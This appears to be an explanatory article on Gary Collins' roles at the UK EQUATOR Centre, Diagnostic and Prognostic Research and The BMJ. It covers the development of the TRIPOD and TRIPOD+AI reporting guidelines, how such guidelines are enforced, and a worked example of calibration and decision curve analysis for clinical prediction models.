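# Gary Collins at the UK EQUATOR Centre, Diagnostic and Prognostic Research and The BMJ

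## Collins' posts and the authority each one carries

Gary Collins is a medical statistician at the University of Birmingham. He studies clinical prediction models, which are formulas and algorithms that estimate a person's risk of having or developing a condition. He led the development of TRIPOD, the 2015 reporting guideline for studies of these models, and TRIPOD+AI, its 2024 update covering machine learning. A reporting guideline lists what a paper must state about a study so that others can judge and repeat it. Collins also directs the UK EQUATOR Centre, the head office of an international network that collects and promotes reporting guidelines for health research. He is the founding editor-in-chief of *Diagnostic and Prognostic Research* and a statistics editor for *The BMJ*, one of the large general medical journals.

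All of this work concerns how researchers publish studies of prediction models, including those built with AI. Collins' authority varies a good deal from post to post.

### Career and current posts

Collins received his doctorate in mathematical statistics from the University of Exeter in 2000. According to his University of Birmingham staff profile, *Professor Gary S. Collins PhD*, he worked at Oxford from 2006 to 2025, alongside Doug Altman, a statistician who spent much of his career trying to improve the medical literature. Collins became a professor there in 2016 and also directed Oxford's Centre for Statistics in Medicine. In 2018 he succeeded Altman as director of the UK EQUATOR Centre. He and Jonathan Deeks, a fellow statistician, published an article about Altman, *The making of a statistician*, in *The BMJ* in December 2025.

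Collins began the TRIPOD project at Oxford in 2010, according to the University of Birmingham's page *Gary Collins*, and ran it with Altman and two colleagues from Utrecht, Carl Moons and Hans Reitsma. Eleven medical journals published TRIPOD in 2015.

Collins moved to Birmingham in 2025 and kept the EQUATOR post. He remains an honorary departmental professor at Oxford, and the University of Oxford's page *Gary Collins* gives his title as "Director of the EQUATOR Network". The EQUATOR Network's *what we do and how we are organised* describes his role more narrowly, listing him as director of the UK centre, current chair of the network and one of five members of its executive group.

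The editorial posts are harder to date. The only source for when he joined *The BMJ* is an undated biography for a master's course, CER Master's *COLLINS, Gary (Prof.)*, which gives 2010. The biography must be early, since he was still working on the first TRIPOD guideline when it was written. It describes him as a member of the "hanging committee", an old name for the meeting where *The BMJ*'s editors discuss papers. It also lists him as an associate editor of *BMC Medical Research Methodology* and an academic editor of *PeerJ* and *PLoS One*.

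*Diagnostic and Prognostic Research* launched in 2017. The University of Oxford announced Collins, Moons and Nancy Cook of Harvard as the journal's editors-in-chief, and the journal still listed all three in 2024.

Collins' posts at *The BMJ* and *Diagnostic and Prognostic Research* are current, since his Birmingham staff profile mentions both journals as of November 2026. The three older posts have probably lapsed, although PeerJ's undated editor's page, *Gary S Collins*, is still online. It is unclear whether he is still an associate editor of *Research Integrity and Peer Review*. BioMed Central's *editorial board* page listed him in that role in May 2025, under his Oxford address.

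### What a clinical prediction model is

A prediction model uses facts about a person, such as age, blood pressure and smoking, to estimate the probability that they have a condition now (a diagnostic model) or will have some event later (a prognostic model). QR4, for example, estimates the probability of a cardiovascular event within ten years, which a doctor can use when deciding whether to suggest drugs or a change of habits. FRAX similarly estimates the probability of a fracture.

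For decades most models came from regression. In the common case, logistic regression, the model multiplies each of the patient's measurements $x_1, \dots, x_k$ by a weight, adds the results up and converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b_0 + b_1x_1 + \dots + b_kx_k)}}$$

The developers estimate the weights $b_0, \dots, b_k$ from the records of past patients. Once they publish those weights, anyone can calculate a new patient's risk or test the model on other data. Random forests and neural networks rarely reduce to a formula that fits on a page, and in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) note that readers sometimes cannot tell which predictors such a model uses. They therefore ask authors to explain how others can get predictions from the model, through a formula, code or some other means, and to state any restrictions on its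 use.

Statisticians judge a model's predictions mainly on discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well the model ranks people who have the outcome above people who do not. The usual measure is the C statistic, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Calibration is how closely the predicted risks match the observed frequencies. For example, about 20 of every 100 people with a predicted risk of 20% should have the outcome. A model can do well on one and poorly on the other. If every predicted risk were halved, the ranking would stay the same, but a doctor who relied on the predictions would undertreat patients.

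Researchers publish thousands of these models a year, and they produced at least 731 studies of covid-19 models in the first twelve months of the pandemic. Collins and colleagues cite many systematic reviews that found two separate faults in such studies: the research was often poorly conducted, and the papers left out key details.

### Reporting, conduct and risk of bias

Suppose a team wants to predict which patients will return to hospital within 30 days of going home. It has records for 10,000 people, but 4,000 of them are missing a blood test that the model needs, so the team drops them and builds the model on the rest. The team states in its paper that it excluded 4,000 people because the software could not handle missing values.

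Item 11 of TRIPOD+AI covers how authors handled missing data and their reasons for omitting any. This paper includes both, so its reporting on that item is complete.

The study is still badly done. Doctors order blood tests for a reason, so patients who never had one are likely to differ from those who did, and many will have been less ill. The team fitted its model to the more heavily tested patients but offers it for use on everyone. A statistician would normally want to keep the 4,000 in and fill the gaps with plausible values estimated from the rest of each record, repeating this several times so that the results reflect the uncertainty in those values.

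Nothing in TRIPOD+AI would stop the team. Collins and colleagues state that the guideline does not prescribe how to develop or evaluate a model and that the checklist "is not a quality appraisal tool". For appraisal they refer readers to a separate instrument, which Moons, Damen and colleagues, including Collins, have since updated in *PROBAST+AI* (2025). The updated version has 34 questions that an assessor answers about a study. Question 4.3, the counterpart of item 11, is whether the researchers handled participants with missing data appropriately. For the readmission model the answer is "no" or "probably no". That answer flags the fault, but the assessor still has to judge how much harm it did.

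PROBAST+AI also separates building a model from testing it. Moons and colleagues compare building to manufacturing a drug, which happens once, and testing to trials of the drug, which can happen many times. The assessor rates the quality of the building and the risk of bias in the testing, meaning the chance that the reported performance is systematically better or worse than the true performance. Question 4.3 appears in both parts, so if the readmission team also tested its model only on patients with complete records, that shortcut counts against both the model and the C statistic in the abstract.

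The two ratings can differ. A second team might test the finished readmission model on every patient at another hospital, handle gaps in the data properly, and find that the model predicts barely better than chance. That evaluation would have a low risk of bias, so readers could trust its result even though the model was poorly built. Conversely, a careless test can make a well-built model look better or worse than it is.

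If the first team had not mentioned the 4,000 patients, its method would have been just as bad, but an assessor would have had to answer "no information" to question 4.3. The practical case for reporting guidelines is that full reporting lets other people find such faults, though it does not correct them. Altman wrote that the reader ["should not have to infer what was probably done"]().

Researchers regularly confuse these things. In *Reporting guideline checklists are not quality evaluation forms* (2020), a UK EQUATOR Centre paper with Collins as last author, Logullo, MacCarthy and colleagues objected to counting how many checklist items a paper meets and treating the percentage as a measure of quality. Reviewers may set the threshold for a good paper at 70% in one review and 80% in another, and two papers with the same score may have left out different things. A consistent threshold would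 not solve the problem, because the readmission paper could still score 100%.

Such a count can measure adherence, the extent to which a paper reports the items in its guideline, if reviewers do it consistently. TRIPOD was unusual in having a scoring form for this purpose, which divides each item into questions with rules for marking them. De Kanter, Kaul and colleagues published a version for the new guideline in *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2026).

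Readers can also make the opposite mistake and treat missing information in a paper as evidence of bias. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia*, a 2026 review, used the older PROBAST instead of PROBAST+AI, partly for comparability with earlier reviews. The other reason was that many of the studies omitted AI-specific details, so the ratings would mostly reflect underreporting "rather than demonstrated bias". That concern is reasonable, but PROBAST+AI lets an assessor who lacks the facts rate a study "unclear" instead of "high". A table full of "unclear" ratings is not much use to a doctor, but it describes the state of the evidence correctly.

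### What each post can require

The EQUATOR Network's stated goals are to maintain a library of guidelines, promote their use, help develop them, and support journals and universities that want to adopt them. Authors do not submit papers to it, so it cannot reject them. KTDRR's *Reporting of Research*, a page from an American centre for disability and rehabilitation research, describes reporting checklists as "not binding on anyone", but notes efforts to persuade journal editors to require them.

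EQUATOR has had some success through persuasion. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors refers to the network in its recommendations, which most biomedical journals follow. But a guideline binds an author only if a journal, funder or university requires its use.

| Collins' post | What he can ask of authors | Who decides on the paper | Is "enforce" the right word? |
|---|---|---|---|
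| Director, UK EQUATOR Centre, and chair of the network | Nothing binding; he can recommend a guideline, train authors and help journals adopt it | The journal | No |
| Statistics editor, *The BMJ* | Corrections, missing details, a new analysis | *The BMJ*'s editors, after hearing his advice | Only when the editors back his request |
| Editor-in-chief, *Diagnostic and Prognostic Research* | Whatever the journal's rules demand, including a completed checklist | He and his fellow editors | Yes, inside that journal |

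In TRIPOD+AI, Collins and colleagues suggest an action for each group that might use the guideline. Funders should "recommend or mandate" it, peer reviewers should use it to check that a paper is complete, and journal editors should "require and enforce" it.

As an editor-in-chief of *Diagnostic and Prognostic Research*, Collins can help write the instructions to authors, send back a manuscript that arrives without its checklist, and turn down a paper whose authors will not supply what is missing. Two or more experts generally review each manuscript, and the editors then decide based on their reports. His authority is limited because he shares the title with others and the journal has to work within the policies of its publisher, BioMed Central.

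As a statistics editor at *The BMJ*, Collins reviews the analysis in a submission and advises the editors on whether to publish it. He could ask the readmission paper's team to put the 4,000 patients back, redo the model and report what changed. Reporting checklists don't cover such changes to how a study is done. An author who refuses runs a real risk of rejection, but the editors make that decision and can weigh the statistical advice against other things, such as the clinical importance of the question.

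These roles overlap more than their formal descriptions show. Collins listed all three of his posts in the declaration of interests for TRIPOD+AI. Moons, the joint first author, declared that he too was an editor-in-chief of *Diagnostic and Prognostic Research*. Richard Riley, another author, was a statistics editor for *The BMJ*, which published the guideline, and Elizabeth Loder was that journal's head of research. Several of the people who wrote the guideline could therefore help enforce it at two journals, which EQUATOR could not do by recommending it. Because of this overlap, and because Collins also helped make the tool for scoring adherence to TRIPOD+AI, findings about whether the guideline works are more convincing when they come from people outside this group.

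Enforcement is also limited to manuscripts submitted to the journal. A team rejected by *Diagnostic and Prognostic Research* can submit the same manuscript to a less demanding journal, and a company that sells a model to hospitals may never write a paper about it. Moons and colleagues describe the use of prediction models in healthcare as largely unregulated, and none of Collins' posts gives him a say over which models hospitals use.

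## Getting reporting guidelines to authors: the UK EQUATOR Centre

The UK EQUATOR Centre tries to make reporting guidelines easy to find and teaches researchers how to use them, because it cannot make anyone use them. Two universities share the work, according to EQUATOR Network's *UK EQUATOR Centre*. Collins' team at Birmingham maintains the network's website and guideline database. The training stayed at Oxford, where Jennifer de Beyer teaches academic writing and Paula Dhiman studies how researchers conduct and report their work. James Harwood, a former software developer in the Oxford group, investigates why authors do not follow guidelines.

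The centre's Publication School teaches early-career researchers to plan, write and publish a paper. The EQUATOR Network advertised the winter 2025–26 school as four online half-days. The centre also works with the UK Health Research Authority and with the Pan American Health Organization, which helped the network add automatic translation to its website in 2023.

### How TRIPOD became TRIPOD+AI

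To develop TRIPOD, Collins, Altman, Moons and Reitsma searched the literature for existing advice on reporting prediction models and drew up 76 candidate items. They invited 20 statisticians, epidemiologists, clinicians and journal editors to Pembroke College, Oxford, for three days in June 2011. Collins (2011) wrote in *Opening up multivariable prediction models* that the group spent a whole day going through the list, which they shortened by 30 to 35 items. After the first session, Trish Groves, then deputy editor of *The BMJ*, had doubted that they would reach the end. Collins expected the remaining work to take up to two years, but it took about three and a half.

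The finished guideline had 37 items. Twenty-five applied to every prediction study, six only to building a model and six only to testing one. A longer companion paper gave the reason for each item and examples of good reporting.

The 2015 guideline was mainly about regression. Collins and Moons announced an update for machine learning in April 2019 and published it five years later. For the update, they used a Delphi survey, in which a panel rates proposals anonymously, sees the group's ratings and then rates again. The survey started with 65 candidate items. The first round had 170 participants and the second had 200. An item normally needed 70% of the panel to rate it desirable or essential. The item on involving patients and the public got 69%, but the steering group kept it for discussion.

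In July 2022, 28 people attended an online meeting to settle the list. They voted on 17 items, nearly all of them new or reworded. The final checklist has 27 items, divided into 52 sub-items.

This process shows what a panel of experts considers essential, but not whether reporting a given item helps readers. The panel was also not very representative of the world's researchers. Of the 200 people in the second round, 70 were from the UK and one was from Africa. However, the working group did include people from large journals other than *The BMJ*, including Robert Golub, then at *JAMA*, and Naomi Lee, then at *The Lancet*.

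### What the checklist makes authors disclose

For the readmission model in the previous section, item 10 requires the team to explain how it arrived at the number of patients and to justify that the number was large enough, separately for building the model and for testing it. A team that used every record it had would still need to show that there were enough.

Item 13 covers class imbalance, where one outcome is much rarer than the other. If only 5% of patients return to hospital, developers sometimes duplicate those patients' records, or discard some of the others, so that both outcomes appear equally often in the training data. A model trained this way will greatly overestimate the risk of return unless the developers correct it. Under this item, developers should therefore report why and how they rebalanced the data and whether they recalibrated the model afterwards.

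Under item 23a, authors should report performance estimates with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups. A model can have a good C statistic across all patients but a poor one among the oldest, for example. Subgroup reporting is part of a new emphasis on fairness in the 2024 version, under which authors should also describe known health inequalities and differences between groups in the data.

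Item 27a requires a paper to explain how users should handle poor or missing input data. The readmission team would find this awkward because it dropped every patient without a blood test and now has to tell a hospital what to do with such patients.

Authors can satisfy some items by stating that they did not do something, such as prepare a protocol, register the study or involve patients. Such a statement still helps readers, who would otherwise have to guess.

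### From the database to the journals

EQUATOR registered TRIPOD+AI as a guideline in development in May 2019 and later gave the finished version its own database record. Each record lists a guideline's publication details and links, but usually not the guidance itself. In the record for Collins and colleagues' statement, EQUATOR directs authors to the statement's supplementary tables for the checklist. As of January 2025, it also told them to keep using the 2015 companion paper until a new one was ready.

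The database held over 400 guidelines in 2021, and the home page offered a search of more than 700 in November 2026. Authors are unlikely to browse that many, so finding the right one depends largely on journals directing them to it. Some journals, including *The BMJ*, require a completed checklist.

Journals have long been an important source of EQUATOR's visitors. In the EQUATOR Network's *Top websites sending users to EQUATOR resources* (2014), the submission system Manuscript Central is by far the largest source, and *The BMJ* ranks first among individual journals. This suggests that many authors looked for a guideline only once they had a finished paper to submit.

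### Choosing a guideline for an AI study

In *Reporting guidelines for studies involving generative artificial intelligence applications*, published in November 2025, Huo, Collins and colleagues counted more than 25 guidelines for studies of AI or machine learning in healthcare. Which guideline to use depends mainly on the study's aim.

| Study | Guideline |
|---|---|
| A team builds a model that estimates each patient's risk of readmission, or tests one on new patients | TRIPOD+AI |
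| Researchers check an algorithm's reading of chest X-rays against a trusted diagnosis | STARD-AI |
| A hospital randomly assigns patients to care with or without the readmission model's alerts | CONSORT-AI |
| Researchers put patients' questions to a chatbot and grade its health advice | CHART |
| One ward tries out the alerts to see whether nurses can use them safely | DECIDE-AI |
| A team uses a large language model to predict readmission from doctors' notes | TRIPOD-LLM |

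Developing and testing a single model can require several guidelines. The readmission team would use TRIPOD+AI for the paper that introduces the model and DECIDE-AI for the early trial run on a ward. If the team then ran a randomised trial, it would follow SPIRIT-AI for the protocol and CONSORT-AI for the results.

Authors can easily choose the wrong guideline for a diagnostic study, because TRIPOD+AI covers models that estimate the probability of a current condition while STARD-AI covers the accuracy of AI-based tests. A paper that builds an X-ray model and then reports how many cases it caught could plausibly fall under both. TRIPOD+AI is the safer choice for reporting how the model was built, since a guideline on test accuracy is less likely to cover that. Imaging researchers will also come across CLAIM, a separate checklist for medical imaging. STARD-AI was still in preparation when TRIPOD+AI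 came out, so authors could not yet use it.

Collins and colleagues aimed TRIPOD+AI mainly at non-generative models, so a team that predicts readmission with a large language model should look to TRIPOD-LLM. TRIPOD-LLM also covers work such as building language models, extracting facts from records and drafting medical documents. CHART is narrower and applies when a generative model summarises clinical evidence or gives health advice. It would cover a study of a chatbot that explains treatments for back pain, while TRIPOD-LLM would cover a study of a model that condenses a patient's notes.

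Someone who has built a risk model might also pick GAMER by mistake, because the EQUATOR Network (2025) lists it under "Artificial intelligence/Machine learning studies". GAMER is for authors who used generative AI to help write their paper, whatever the paper is about. If the readmission team used a chatbot to draft its paper, it would need GAMER as well as TRIPOD+AI.

Huo and colleagues also warn authors not to drop the guideline for their basic study design. A randomised trial of a chatbot should still follow CONSORT, the general guideline for trials, and an observational study should follow STROBE. Huo and all three colleagues helped write CHART, and Collins is also an author of TRIPOD-LLM, so they know the guidelines well but are not neutral judges of them. They concede that CHART's scope is narrow and that some TRIPOD-LLM items will not apply to every use. They did not test whether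 authors who read their advice choose the right guideline.

### GoodReports and the problem of timing

The centre did run such a test for older, general guidelines. In January 2018 it launched GoodReports, a website where authors answered questions about their study, were recommended one of 16 guidelines and got a checklist to fill in. Struthers, Harwood and colleagues (2021), in *GoodReports*, studied authors submitting to *BMJ Open*, who could have their manuscripts checked by software that included the GoodReports questionnaire. The software came from Penelope.ai, a company that Harwood owned.

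Two assessors read parts of 100 manuscripts and decided which guideline each needed. They agreed with the questionnaire in 73 cases. It recommended the wrong guideline in 21 and missed a suitable one in six. Some authors misread a question about whether their data were exclusively qualitative. The AI guidelines are harder to tell apart than most of those 16, so authors probably make at least as many mistakes with them.

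Authors who used the software were more likely to send the journal a checklist. Over six days in May 2018, staff had to ask for a missing checklist from 10 of 69 authors who had used it (14%) and 41 of 136 who had not (30%). Using the software was optional, so more careful authors may have been more likely to choose it. The researchers also checked the same 69 submissions and found 16 without a checklist, so staff had missed some.

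Manuscripts hardly changed after their authors filled in a GoodReports checklist. The team compared 20 manuscripts before and after, and found that the methods sections went from 57% to 60% complete. Fifteen manuscripts did not improve, and six of the eleven improved items were in a single manuscript. The only TRIPOD manuscript reported 11 of 18 items both times. In a separate survey, 74% of users who answered the question said they had changed their manuscript after using the checklist.

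The study was small, and the assessors knew which version they were reading, but a plausible explanation is that the advice came too late. By submission, the co-authors have approved the text and the study is over, so a checklist can't make up for a sample size calculation that nobody did in advance.

Struthers and colleagues therefore wanted to reach authors while they were still writing. An earlier randomised trial gave them some hope, as it had found that COBWEB, a writing tool based on CONSORT, made trial reports more complete. The centre next built the guideline's items into an article template and tested it in a randomised trial, with Collins as last author.

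In a randomized trial, Struthers, Harwood and colleagues (2025) found no reliable evidence that providing authors with customized article templates improves completeness of reporting. Completeness differed between the groups by about 7 percentage points (95% confidence interval −5 to 18). The trial missed its recruitment target and more people dropped out than expected. It was therefore too small to rule out a useful benefit, but the centre has no good grounds for claiming one.

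### Who used the old website

Harwood (2024) examined EQUATOR's main website in his Oxford doctoral thesis, *Refining reporting guidelines using behaviour change theory*. Collins was one of his four supervisors. For the chapter on the website, *Describing who visits EQUATOR's website for disseminating reporting guidelines*, Harwood used Google Analytics to count visitors and see which pages they opened. He added his own tracking to record when they downloaded a checklist or followed a link to a published guideline. For two weeks, a pop-up asked people who seemed about to leave, "Why are you leaving?"

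The site had 830,134 users in 2021, about 150,000 more than the year before. In 54% of their 1.2 million visits, the person opened one page and left without clicking through to a guideline or interacting with the page in any other way. Nearly two-thirds of all visits lasted less than ten seconds. About one visitor in four clicked on a link to a checklist or guideline.

Even that figure overstates how many people read the guidance. The links to published guidelines mostly led to a page on PubMed, an index of medical papers, and authors still had to find the article from there and possibly pay for it. For some guidelines, visitors went straight to the checklist. They opened the STROBE checklist about 15 times as often as they followed the link to the full STROBE guidance.

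TRIPOD did better in this respect. In the first half of 2022, visitors viewed its record in 15,240 sessions, 4,678 users opened the link to the publication, and 3,960 opened the checklist. Some people may have opened both, so the share who went further was roughly 30% to 60%, though users and sessions are not quite the same unit. TRIPOD was also one of 13 guidelines, out of more than 500, whose records appeared in over 1% of visits. All 13 were on the home page's list of guidelines for the main study types, which suggests that a specialised guideline gets little benefit from being in the database alone.

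People mostly found the site if they already knew what they wanted. It ranked first on Google for "STROBE guidelines", and 36% of searchers clicked on it, but it ranked 29th for "how to write an epidemiological report", and no searchers clicked on it there.

These figures don't explain why visitors behaved as they did. Google counts browser cookies, so it counts one person with two devices as two users. Half of the visits came from unknown sources, probably because many journals still used an outdated form of EQUATOR's web address. Harwood could not tell how many of those visitors were submitting a paper. A short visit is not always a failure, since one person who answered the pop-up had only wanted the address to pass on to someone else.

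The survey adds very little because only 33 of the 25,660 people shown the question replied. Several respondents had not found what they needed or thought the site was too complicated, and two seemed to be looking for a journal's formatting rules. Harwood went on to design the replacement, so he had some incentive to find fault with the old site. But the main results are simple counts, and they are unfavourable to the centre that employed him and supervised the work.

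### The redesigned site

Harwood identified 32 influences on whether authors follow reporting guidelines and collected 128 ideas for changing them. He chose to redesign the website because a redesign was affordable and could put many of those ideas into practice. The old site sent authors elsewhere for the guidance, but the new platform can hold it, with a page for each item, definitions that appear when a reader points at a word, and space for discussion. According to EQUATOR Network's *About this platform*, guideline developers can edit the text themselves. The design also calls for prominent links to related guidelines, with advice on when to use each one, which could help authors choose among the growing number of AI guidelines.

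The new home page is aimed at people who have not finished writing. It presents guidelines as a way to turn a blank page into a manuscript and mentions funding applications and study protocols as other uses. This fits what the centre learned from GoodReports, although templates meant to help authors at the writing stage had already been tested in a trial without clear success.

The evidence on the redesign so far comes from interviews about an early version. For the thesis chapter *Refining the intervention*, Harwood set out to interview ten researchers who used qualitative methods. They saw the top of the home page for five seconds and said what they thought the site was for, then explored it while thinking aloud. Between two sessions they used parts of a guideline in their own writing, and he checked whether they had understood it. Such interviews are a sensible way to find faults in a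 design, but without a comparison group they could not show that the site makes papers more complete. The prototype also covered only SRQR, a guideline for qualitative research, whose users may have little in common with a team training a neural network.

In the slides *Redesigning reporting guidelines*, Harwood planned a feasibility study for 2025 and an evaluation for 2026. The evaluation would measure whether people reach the guidance, use it and return to it, and whether their papers adhere to it. No results from either study seem to have appeared yet. The EQUATOR Network's public live dashboard shows how many people view each guideline's record and click through from it, but not what authors then do with their manuscripts.

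By April 2026 the platform had item-by-item pages for STROBE and for STARD, the general guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies. TRIPOD+AI had a page in the new design, but its checklists were still PDFs attached to the 2024 paper.

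## Checking a prediction study's statistics at The BMJ

*The BMJ* can refuse a paper, so unlike the UK EQUATOR Centre it can set conditions, including a completed reporting checklist. The journal's instructions to authors, *Article types and preparation*, require a research team to submit the checklist for its type of study and give the manuscript page on which each item appears. BMJ, the company that owns the journal, sets the same rule in its *Reporting guidelines*. For prediction models, the journal's instructions name TRIPOD. As of May 2025 they did not mention TRIPOD+AI, which had replaced TRIPOD a year earlier, although an author who looked up TRIPOD would probably have found the update.

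The page numbers save reviewers some searching. For the readmission model, a reviewer could go straight to the paragraph where the team explains that it dropped 4,000 patients. But authors can enter a page number for an item they barely cover there, so someone still has to read the page.

Since May 2024 authors must also submit the code behind their results. The editors do not formally review it, but they and readers can inspect it. Outside clinical trials, authors need only state whether they will share their data. A reader could therefore see how the readmission team's program discarded those patients, but might not be able to run it on the original records.

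### From submission to decision

*The BMJ* receives around 3,500 research papers a year, according to its *Guidance for BMJ Patient and Public Reviewers*. The editors reject about 80% of them without consulting outside reviewers, for example because they are too specialised or not original enough. At this stage the editors may read only the abstract. A paper on a model built at one hospital for one rare disease could easily be rejected without a statistics editor seeing it, however good its statistics. The journal accepts less than 5% of research submissions, or fewer than 175 papers a year.

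The 700 or so papers that get past the editors usually go to at least two specialists in the field. The journal also invites patients and members of the public to review clinical research. Reviewers have signed their reports since 1999. In 2014 two of the journal's editors, Groves and Loder, announced in *Prepublication histories and open peer review at The BMJ* that it would publish those reports with every accepted research paper, along with earlier versions of the manuscript, the authors' replies and the report of the editors' meeting. The published reports include statisticians' reviews. Reviewers can send the editors private comments only if they have concerns about the integrity of the work, so authors normally see every objection to their paper.

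The editors also arrange a specialist statistical review for some papers, "as required". The statistics editors review more than 500 articles a year. That would be most of the 700 if each review covered a different research paper, but some are probably repeat reviews of revised manuscripts.

The last stage is the manuscript meeting, where research editors and one statistician discuss the paper. The statistician varies between meetings. It was Angie Wade at the meeting reported by assistant editor Villanueva (2016) and Tim Cole at the one reported by research editor Ladher (2022).

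Ladher was writing to researchers about their review of surgery for sciatica. Cole thought the review looked well done and raised two queries. He doubted that a conference abstract contained enough information to go into the analysis. He also questioned the paper's last sentence, which suggested surgery for people who needed rapid relief from leg pain, since surely every patient wants that. The research editors had many more queries, and their main worry was how much the review added to earlier reviews. They asked for a revision and did not promise to publish it.

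According to Ladher's letter, the editors make the final decision. The BMJ (2016) had described the process a little differently in a blog post, which said that the research editors and a consulting statistician decide together which papers to publish. The post was about a paper on the "weekend effect", the reported rise in deaths among patients admitted to hospital at weekends. *The BMJ* had rejected the paper after four outside experts reviewed it, and three of them then told the journal they had hoped to see it published. The editors took responsibility for the rejection and admitted that they might have been wrong.

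A reviewer's support does not guarantee publication. It is harder to tell how often the editors overrule a statistician's objections, because the journal normally keeps the files of rejected papers confidential.

*Decision on Manuscript ID BMJ-2019-052733.R1* (2019) shows a statistician's concerns delaying The BMJ's decision on a review of deep learning studies in medical imaging. An editor thanked the authors for their revision, which had answered seven reviewers, and asked them to address a few remaining concerns from Richard Riley, the journal's statistical consultant, before a final decision. The University of Oxford lists the review among Collins' publications, so he was one of the authors answering Riley's points, and one of the journal's statisticians was checking another's work. Readers can at least see this because the reviews are signed.

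The statisticians named in these files are Wade, Cole and Riley. The rest of this section describes the team's checks, and Collins' own reviews may differ in emphasis.

### The statistics editors' list of common faults

Collins helped write the team's advice to authors. He and Riley drafted *On the 12th Day of Christmas, a Statistician Sent to Me* (Riley, Cole and colleagues, 2022), which lists 12 problems that the statistics editors regularly meet. It appeared in the journal's Christmas issue and is full of jokes, but the advice is serious. The team first discussed the list at its annual meeting in December 2019 but did not settle it until 2022, because too many papers were waiting for review. At its annual meetings, the team also goes over its "sin bin", which includes faulty papers that slipped through.

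The list came from an internal survey of the statistics editors, who did not count how often each fault occurred. It is good evidence of what they will object to, but weaker evidence of how common each fault is. Half of the items matter especially for AI models: missing data, splitting continuous variables, clustering, variable selection, calibration and overinterpretation. The others are vague research questions, reliance on P values, assuming every relationship is linear, careless comparison of subgroups, misread statistics in meta-analyses and untested assumptions.

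Collins also co-wrote CHAMP, a 2021 checklist for assessing the statistics in medical papers.

### Faults in the data and the model

Many authors do not report how much of their data is missing or what they did about it. Often the first sign is that the analysis contains fewer patients than the study recruited. If the authors left out patients with incomplete records, as the readmission team did, the statistics editors may ask them to put those patients back and estimate the missing values.

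In observational studies of associations, filling every gap with the average value can bias the results, and so can treating "missing" as a separate category. Riley and colleagues often prefer multiple imputation, which fills in the missing values several times, and they expect authors to list the variables used for it. A statistician would suggest this method for the readmission model. It usually assumes that the recorded data account for which values are missing. If doctors ordered the blood test because a patient looked ill, and nobody recorded that, the estimates could still be wrong.

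Authors also lose information when they split a continuous measurement into two groups. A cut at 130 mm Hg separates patients with systolic blood pressures of 129 and 131 but treats those at 131 and 220 as the same. In one example that Riley and colleagues cite, splitting a variable at its median reduced statistical power as much as discarding a third of the data would. In another, a trial's required sample size fell from 800 to 88 when the researchers decided to analyse a depression score on its full scale. If researchers try several cut points and keep the one with the most impressive result, that result often fails to replicate in new patients.

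This fault is easy to spot in a table with rows such as "under 130" and "130 or over", and reviewers outside the statistics team also catch it. Annina Schmid, an outside reviewer of the sciatica paper, asked why the authors had split symptom duration and study size into two categories each. The statistics editors ask authors to keep the original scale and often to test for a curve. A Danish study found higher death rates at both low and high LDL cholesterol, which a straight line would have missed. Random forests and neural networks can fit such curves automatically, but only if developers give them the actual measurements.

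Clustering arises when patients come from several hospitals. Patients at the same hospital share doctors and procedures and come from the population it serves, so their outcomes tend to be more alike than those of patients picked at random. An analysis that ignores this can give biased results or misleading confidence intervals. Suppose 10% of patients return within 30 days at one hospital and 20% at another of the same size. A model that ignores the difference might predict an average of 15% at both, which matches the overall rate but is too high for the first hospital and too low for the second.

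A statistician will suspect that a team ignored differences between hospitals when it describes data from 20 hospitals and never mentions them again. The team must then justify its choice or redo the analysis. One common remedy is a multilevel model, which allows each hospital its own baseline risk. A hospital outside the study has no estimated baseline, so the developers still have to explain which baseline to use there.

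The statistics editors frequently criticise how authors choose their predictors. A common method is to test each candidate on its own and keep those with a small P value. But doctors use the predictors together, so a predictor's value depends on how much it adds to the others. Riley and colleagues give the example of a model for recurrent blood clots in the veins. Age had no statistically significant effect when the researchers tested it alone, so this method would have excluded it. After they adjusted for the other predictors, its effect was significant and ran in the opposite direction.

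A machine learning team can make the same mistake if it starts with hundreds of variables from hospital records and screens them this way before training. The statistics editors will ask the authors to justify the method and may suggest starting with all the candidate variables and using a technique such as the lasso, which shrinks the weights of weak predictors, some to zero.

### Calibration in a worked example

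Most authors who submit prediction models to *The BMJ* concentrate on discrimination and neglect calibration. An invented example shows what they can miss. A model gives 800 untreated patients a 10% risk of some event and another 200 a 40% risk.

| Group | Patients | Predicted risk | Events expected | Events observed | Observed risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower risk | 800 | 10% | 80 | 40 | 5% |
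| Higher risk | 200 | 40% | 80 | 40 | 20% |
| Total | 1,000 | 16% on average | 160 | 80 | 8% |

The model expects 160 events and 80 occur, so it overstates the risk twofold in both groups.

To calculate the C statistic, a statistician pairs each of the 80 patients who had the event with each of the 920 who did not, which makes 73,600 pairs. The model ranks a pair correctly if it gave the higher risk to the patient who had the event. That happens in 40 × 760 = 30,400 pairs. In another 36,800 pairs both patients have the same predicted risk, and each of these counts as half:

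$$C = \frac{30{,}400 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 36{,}800}{73{,}600} \approx 0.66$$

Halving every prediction would perfectly calibrate the model in both groups but leave the C statistic at 0.66. A reader who saw only the C statistic could not tell the faulty model from the corrected one.

A doctor who treats anyone with a predicted risk of 30% or more would treat all 200 patients in the higher group if they used the original model, but nobody if they used the corrected one. The observed risk in that group is 20%, which is below the treatment threshold.

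Decision curve analysis, which Riley and colleagues recommend for investigating such effects, puts a value on this. A threshold of 30% implies that treating one person who would have had the event is worth treating 70/30, or about 2.3, people who would not. The original model leads doctors to treat 40 of the first kind and 160 of the second. Its net benefit per 1,000 patients is therefore

$$40 - 160 \times \frac{0.30}{0.70} \approx -29$$

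Treating nobody scores zero, so on these terms the hospital would do better without the model.

With a threshold of 15%, the error would do no harm, because doctors using either version would send the same 200 patients for treatment. The net benefit would be about 12 per 1,000. Riley and colleagues write that in practice, too, a poorly calibrated model can still be useful, depending on how large the error is and whether it falls near the risk at which doctors act. They give the example of a published model for deaths after a type of brain haemorrhage. It had a promising C statistic of 0.81, but its predictions were somewhat off between 5% and 20%, which would matter if doctors made decisions in that range.

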